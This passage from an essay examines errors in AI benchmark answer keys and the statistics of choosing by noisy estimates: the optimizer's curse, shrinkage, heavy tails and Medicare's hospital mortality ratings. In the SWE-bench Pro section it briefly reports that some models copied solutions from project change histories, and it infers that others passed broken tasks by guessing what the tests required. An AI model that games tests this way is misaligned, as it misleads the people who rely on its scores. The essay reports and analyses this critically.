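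The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which a strong model often failed and where faulty tests are bound to be common. The audit found faulty tests in 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full 500, and did not cover the 362 tasks outside its sample. A model that failed those 82 and passed everything else would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room to measure further progress.

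OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which also has a public set of tasks. It withdrew the recommendation about five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate review by engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken. Nobody reported a human review of the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share may be higher.

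Some of these errors raise scores. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the public tasks, but the engineers judged only 66 per cent to be sound, so each of these models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14 per cent of the set. Tests too lax to catch an incomplete solution would explain some of these passes, but the engineers chose that as the main fault for only 9.4 per cent of the set. The models must therefore have passed some tasks with a different main fault, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by knowing the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

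Outsiders found the errors in a third public test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which has 2,500 questions by subject experts across dozens of fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions against published papers. It judged about 29 per cent of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, later put the error rate at 18 per cent. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse published a smaller set of vetted questions. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, have since revised the exam and warn that faulty items can distort comparisons between models.

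| Benchmark | Access | Part audited | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Private | All 350 problems | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Public part | 731 tasks, after an automated filter | About 30% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Public | Chemistry and biology questions | About 29% |

These percentages can't show whether private tests contain more errors than public ones, because the auditors looked at different subjects, chose their samples differently and counted different things as errors. Publishing a test doesn't ensure that anyone finds its errors early. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI released its audit, and FrontierMath's correction came 19 months after the benchmark was announced.

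Better tools may explain more of the timing than access does. Epoch and OpenAI both used AI to look for faults, and OpenAI says such faults are much easier to detect than they were even a short time ago. A private benchmark can benefit as much as a public one if its owner runs the check.

Publishing a benchmark's answers lets outsiders check them. FutureHouse and Alibaba could examine the exam's answers without waiting for its makers to suspect a problem or give permission, whereas outsiders who doubted FrontierMath's 5 per cent estimate could do little to test it. Privacy therefore hid the wrong answers and probably delayed their discovery, though these cases don't show by how long. It didn't cause the errors, and it made the wrong answers harder to memorise, which reduced the harm they could do.

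### Checking a test without giving it away

Epoch AI has published 12 FrontierMath problems, which are too few to correct the benchmark but could help to estimate its error rate. If it had published 30 chosen at random and readers had checked them thoroughly, about 13 would have turned out to be faulty, far more than an error rate of 5 per cent would produce. But it is hard to get readers to check problems thoroughly. One of the public problems, from a set dated February 2025, was misstated until January 2026, when Epoch noticed that several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

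Releasing old problems for inspection would reveal more about the answer key, provided the problems are drawn at random or each batch is released on a fixed date. Once most models can solve a problem, it no longer helps distinguish between them, which is a reason to release it. But these are also the problems whose keys are most likely to be right. If only they were released, the wrong answers would stay private, among the problems that no model seems able to solve.

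Benchmark developers could also replace the private set regularly, testing models on each new batch immediately and then publishing it. No model could have memorised the batch, and everyone could inspect the answers afterwards. But batches will differ in difficulty, so a higher score next month might mean only that the problems were easier. Writing new problems is also expensive when each has to occupy a specialist for hours or days.

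For a test like FrontierMath, confidential outside reviewers seem the best option, as they did for the tax formula. They should solve a sample of problems before seeing the key. Because the answers are hard to guess, if two people independently reach the same number and the key has a different one, that is strong evidence that the key is wrong. AI models can do much of the initial checking, but different models make some of the same mistakes, so a person should make the final decision.

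Some mathematics benchmarks don't need a secret answer key. Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 unsolved problems requires a model to supply a proof in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can verify. There is no known answer to leak or get wrong. Epoch acknowledges that translating problems into Lean can still introduce errors, particularly in the 18 statements that AI translated. Unsolved problems are also a poor way to compare models that can't solve any of them.

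Most of these repairs need the owner's cooperation. Under the terms Epoch described, it would need OpenAI's written permission to give the commissioned FrontierMath problems to outside reviewers or to publish old ones. A company whose models compete on a benchmark shouldn't be able to decide who checks the answers.

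## Shrinking noisy estimates toward the average

The usual remedy for regressional failure is to shrink estimates toward an average. An example of this failure is picking a model that benchmark errors happen to favour. Shrinkage works well for ordinary cases, but it can lead people to pass over an option that really is exceptional. In Medicare's hospital ratings, it made small hospitals with high death rates look normal.

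### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the disappointment that follows from choosing the option with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three projects are each worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates all three, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and chooses the project with the highest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so on average the analyst expects 0.85 more than the project delivers.

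Real differences between the projects reduce the disappointment, because the best one needs less luck to be chosen. But they reduce it less than the original paper reported. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler explained that an error in their simulation had understated the curse. When the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the analyst picks the best project 73 per cent of the time.

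### Deriving the correction

Let *G* be an option's true value and *M* = *G* + noise its measured value. The true values average 0 and have variance τ². The noise is independent of them and has variance σ². If we estimate *G* by multiplying the measurement by a weight *w*, the error is

*wM* − *G* = *w* × noise − (1 − *w*)*G*,

and the average squared error is *w*²σ² + (1 − *w*)²τ². Lowering *w* reduces the first term, which comes from the noise, but increases the second, because it also flattens real differences. The sum is smallest when *w*σ² = (1 − *w*)τ², which gives

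*w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If the true values average *m* instead of 0, the estimate becomes *m* + *w*(*M* − *m*). When the true values and the noise are both normally distributed, this is also the exact Bayesian estimate, and no other rule has a smaller average squared error. In practice, *m* and τ² are usually unknown, but hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate them from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, identifies this analysis as Smith and Winkler's method.

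Suppose both variances are 1, so *w* is one half. The highest of three measurements then averages 1.20, and the option with that measurement is worth 0.60 on average, which matches the shrunk estimate. The analyst is no longer disappointed but still chooses the same option, because with equal noise and a common average, every measurement gets the same weight and the ranking can't change.

Shrinking can change the ranking when some measurements are noisier than others. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1. Option A measures 3 with noise of standard deviation 2, and option B measures 1 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the estimates are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. An analyst who picks B will miss the better option 42 per cent of the time, but B is still the better bet if the true values follow the assumed distribution.

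### An option that measures 8

Now suppose the true values are still centred on 0, but 99 per cent of options are ordinary, with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 per cent are exceptional, with a standard deviation of 10. One option has a measured value of 8, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2.

The overall variance of the true values is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. An analyst who assumes a bell curve with this variance uses a weight of 1.99/5.99 = 0.33 and estimates the option's value at 2.7. The correct calculation takes three steps:

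1. Measurements have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 for ordinary options and 100 + 4 = 104 for exceptional ones. A reading of 8 is therefore 3.6 standard deviations from the centre for an ordinary option, but only 0.8 for an exceptional one.
2. Multiplying each group's share by its probability density at 8 gives 0.99 × 0.000296 = 0.000293 for ordinary options and 0.01 × 0.0288 = 0.000288 for exceptional ones. The option therefore has a 49.5 per cent chance of being exceptional.
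3. It is worth 8 × 1/5 = 1.6 on average if it is ordinary and 8 × 100/104 = 7.7 if it is exceptional. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 4.6.

An analyst who uses the bell curve will choose an alternative that is certainly worth 3.5 over the noisy option, and lose 1.1 on average by doing so. The noisy option is worth more than the alternative only about half the time, but when it is, it is usually worth much more.

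This is an extremal failure. The weight of 0.33 is a compromise between 0.2, which suits ordinary options, and 0.96, which suits exceptional ones. At a reading of 6, the correct estimate is 1.5, lower than the bell curve's 2.0. At a reading of 10, the correct estimate is 9.4, but the bell curve gives 3.3. As in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a straight line fitted to too narrow a range, the rule works tolerably for common readings but fails for rare ones, which are where an analyst searching for the highest reading will look.

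The single case makes shrinkage look worse than it is. The table shows the results of 1,000 comparisons between a random option from this population and a rival worth 3.5. Gains and losses are relative to always taking the rival.

| Rule | Takes the option above | Exceptional options | Ordinary options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement at face value | 3.5 | +24.1 | −151.8 | −127.7 |
| Bell-curve shrinkage | 10.5 | +17.7 | 0.0 | +17.7 |
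| Correct calculation | 7.6 | +21.7 | −0.6 | +21.0 |

Bell-curve shrinkage makes the extremal failure worse, reducing the gain from exceptional options by 6.4 compared with taking measurements at face value. But it also avoids a loss of 151.8 on ordinary options that got a lucky reading, so the analyst is far better off with the faulty correction than with none.

An analyst who kept track of results could also discover the mistake. About 1.5 options in 1,000 measure above 10.5, and these turn out to be worth about 15 on average, while their shrunk estimates average about 5. The gap would show that the correction was too strong for high readings. The rejected options provide no such evidence, because nobody finds out what they were worth.

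### When an outlier deserves distrust

The advice reverses if the outliers are in the measurements instead of the options. Suppose all the options are ordinary, but 1 per cent of the measurements have noise with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 2. The table compares the correct estimates in both situations with the bell-curve estimates from the first situation.

| Measurement | Bell curve | 1% of options exceptional | 1% of measurements badly wrong |
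|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 |

In the last column, an option that measures 12 is a worse choice than one that measures 4, because the reading of 12 is almost certainly a mistake. Shrinking every measurement by the same factor would still rank that option first. So when the noise is equal across options, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking may have been wrong to begin with.

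El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a general version of this contrast in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail usually accounts for the extreme scores, so it decides whether strict selection helps or harms. (Heavy-tailed errors in a reward model can defeat a KL penalty for a similar reason.)

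How much selection it takes to cause harm varies enormously. With a bounded goal and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection may become counterproductive once the selected share falls to about the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. Even when the goal and the proxy have a correlation of 0.99, that threshold is the top 14 per cent. But in another example, where the goal also follows a power law and the error is small, the harm begins only at about the top one in four million. In that case, an analyst choosing among a few hundred options could trust the outliers, even though the error has the heavier tail.

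Independence is a strong assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it for normally distributed variables. If *c* is the covariance between the true value and the error, the correct weight becomes

(τ² + *c*)/(τ² + σ² + 2*c*).

With τ² = 4 and σ² = 1, the weight is 0.8 when *c* is 0, but 1 when *c* is −1. A negative covariance could arise if a cautious rater avoids extreme marks. Such a rater has already shrunk the marks, so an analyst who shrinks them again will underrate the best candidates.

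An analyst often can't tell from one set of measurements which tail is heavier, because an exceptional option and a bad reading both look like outliers. Measuring again can help if the two errors are independent. In the example with exceptional options, a second reading of 8 raises the correct estimate from 4.6 to 7.7. Even the bell-curve estimate rises to 4.0, which is enough for the analyst to choose the option over the rival. If the first reading was a mistake, the second will probably be much lower.

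### Limiting how far an estimate can move

The statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed a fix in the early 1970s that doesn't require a second measurement. Their limited-translation estimators shrink as usual, but never move an estimate more than a fixed distance from its measurement. Ordinary readings get the full benefit of shrinkage, while extreme ones keep most of their distance from the average.

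Shrinkage can raise the error for a particular option even when it lowers the total error. Stein's paradox, which made shrinkage look safe, concerns only the total. It shows that when an analyst estimates three or more normal means with equal noise, a suitable form of shrinkage always lowers the expected total squared error. In the example with exceptional options, bell-curve shrinkage lowers the overall average squared error from 4 to 1.3 but raises it from 4 to 45 for the exceptional options. Limiting how far each estimate can move to 2 reduces the error for exceptional options to 6.1 and also slightly lowers the overall error, to 1.25.

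A limit that is too tight brings back the optimizer's curse. With a limit of 2, the option that measures 8 gets an estimate of 6, although it is worth only 4.6 on average. Over 1,000 comparisons with the rival, the analyst gains 23.5 from exceptional options but loses 15.5 on lucky ordinary ones, for a net gain of 8.0, less than half of what plain shrinkage achieves. A limit of 4 gives a net gain of 21.0, almost the same as the correct calculation. To choose the limit, the analyst therefore still needs some idea of how common exceptional options are, which is the knowledge that was missing.

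Companies that run many online experiments often use the same data to choose a winning design and to estimate how much it helps, which exaggerates the benefit. In a more recent paper on hybrid shrinkage, Mudd and colleagues (2025) give each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so the results depend less on the assumed distribution.

### Death rates at small hospitals

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, used shrinkage to estimate the hospital death rates on its Hospital Compare website. About 15 per cent of heart-attack patients who reach a hospital alive die within 30 days. Some hospitals treat only a few such patients a year, while one in New York treats about two a day. Raw death rates at small hospitals are therefore very noisy. A hospital with five patients and a true death rate of 28 per cent has a 19 per cent chance of recording no deaths, which would give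 it the best possible raw rate.

Medicare's model adjusts for each patient's age and illnesses and then estimates an effect for each hospital. It assumes the hospital effects follow a single bell curve around one national average, so it pulls estimates for small hospitals strongly toward that average. As a rough illustration, suppose true death rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around 15 per cent. With 20 patients, the noise in a hospital's raw rate has a standard deviation of 8 points, and the weight on that rate is 4/(4 + 64) = 0.06. If six of the 20 patients die, the raw rate of 30 per cent shrinks to 15.9 per cent. With 2,000 patients, the weight is 0.86.

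This would be reasonable if small hospitals were, on average, as safe as large ones. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that Medicare's model significantly underestimated deaths at small hospitals. Adding each hospital's volume, the number of patients it treats, improved the predictions. There was little doubt that volume and survival were linked. Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010) found that higher volume went with lower 30-day mortality for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Normand had helped develop Medicare's model.

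*Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, by George, Ročková and colleagues (2017), fitted Medicare's model and several alternatives to two years of records, then tested their predictions against deaths in the next six months. The researchers compared 1,302 patients at the smallest fifth of hospitals with 6,510 similar patients at the largest fifth. Matching was important because patients at the small hospitals were older, 84 on average compared with 78, and already had a higher risk of dying.

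| | Smallest hospitals | Matched patients at largest hospitals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Model with volume added | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |

Medicare's model predicted about 301 deaths at the smallest hospitals, but 369 patients died. Each hospital had too few patients to reveal the error, which became clear only when their results were combined. The comparison doesn't prove that low volume causes deaths, because patients at small hospitals may have been sicker in ways the records don't show, and better hospitals may attract more patients. But when George and colleagues used the number of beds instead of volume, smaller hospitals still had higher death rates.

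### Shrinking toward hospitals of similar size

George and colleagues still shrink each hospital's estimate, but toward an average that depends on the hospital's characteristics, such as its volume. In their simplest version, the expected hospital effect falls linearly with the logarithm of volume, and the fitted slope implies that doubling a hospital's volume lowers the odds of death by about 7 per cent. Their fullest model uses a more flexible curve and adds nurse and resident staffing and the ability to perform certain heart procedures. It also lets the benefit of a large hospital vary with the patient's age.

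The researchers then classified each hospital by whether the 95 per cent interval for its death rate lay below, across or above the national average.

| Hospitals | Model | Low mortality | Average | High mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Medicare's | 33 | 4,333 | 30 |
| All | Fullest | 58 | 3,310 | 1,028 |
| Smallest quarter | Medicare's | 0 | 1,116 | 0 |
| Smallest quarter | Fullest | 0 | 210 | 906 |
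| Largest quarter | Medicare's | 32 | 1,047 | 20 |
| Largest quarter | Fullest | 57 | 1,038 | 4 |

Most of the change is small hospitals moving from the average category to the high-mortality one. Of the 57 large hospitals rated low-mortality under the fullest model, 28 had been rated average under Medicare's model.

However, the 906 small hospitals each have so few patients that their ratings depend largely on their size and other characteristics, so the ratings are not 906 separate findings. A very good small hospital may get a bad rating because similar hospitals do badly. Suppose the average death rate for small hospitals is 20 per cent, and one of them loses only one patient in 20. Under the same rough assumptions as before, shrinking its raw rate of 5 per cent toward the national average gives 14.4 per cent, while shrinking it toward the average for small hospitals gives 19.3 per cent.

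George and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest publishing each estimate with its uncertainty and looking for characteristics that distinguish the better small hospitals. They also mention replacing the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution, such as a *t* or Cauchy. This would shrink extreme estimates less, but a hospital with 20 patients would still have little evidence in its favour.

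### The case for one national average

Medicare's approach has a serious defence. George and colleagues, citing *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* by Ash and others, report that the agency's mandate is to compare a hospital's mortality with the mortality predicted nationally for the same kinds of patients. If the comparison took volume into account, a small hospital would only have to match other small hospitals, and the rating would leave out the difference in mortality between small and large hospitals, which patients need to know about.

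But this argument is about the standard for comparison, which is a separate choice from the average used for shrinkage. George and colleagues pull a small hospital's estimate toward the rate at similar hospitals, but still compare the result with the national average of 15 per cent, so a small hospital gets no allowance for its size.

It is unfair to label a hospital dangerous on the basis of three or four patients, which is a good reason not to publish a confident rating. But calling the hospital average isn't neutral either. Hospital Compare described most hospitals as "no different than the national average", and a patient could easily take that as reassurance. For small hospitals, it would have been more honest to use a label such as "too few patients to tell" and give the average death rate at hospitals of that size.

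Compared with publishing raw rates, Medicare's shrinkage mostly hid bad outliers. In George and colleagues' data, raw death rates clearly fall as volume rises, but the hospital effects estimated by Medicare's model show no such pattern among small hospitals. Differences between patients explain some of the raw pattern but, as the matched comparison shows, not all of it. Neither Silber's team nor George's measured whether patients chose worse hospitals because of the ratings, so there is no direct evidence that shrinkage increased deaths.

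Shrinking an excellent small hospital's rate toward the national average hides its good record, although a raw rate based on 20 patients wouldn't have distinguished skill from luck very well. Shrinking it toward the average for similar hospitals makes the error for that hospital worse, even though it makes small hospitals' ratings more accurate on average.

Medicare replaced Hospital Compare with a site called Care Compare in 2020. The agency had apparently not adopted volume-based averages by then, because *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020) still suggested that it might find them useful. That study applied them to aortic valve replacement, which low-volume hospitals often perform and whose outcomes depend strongly on volume.
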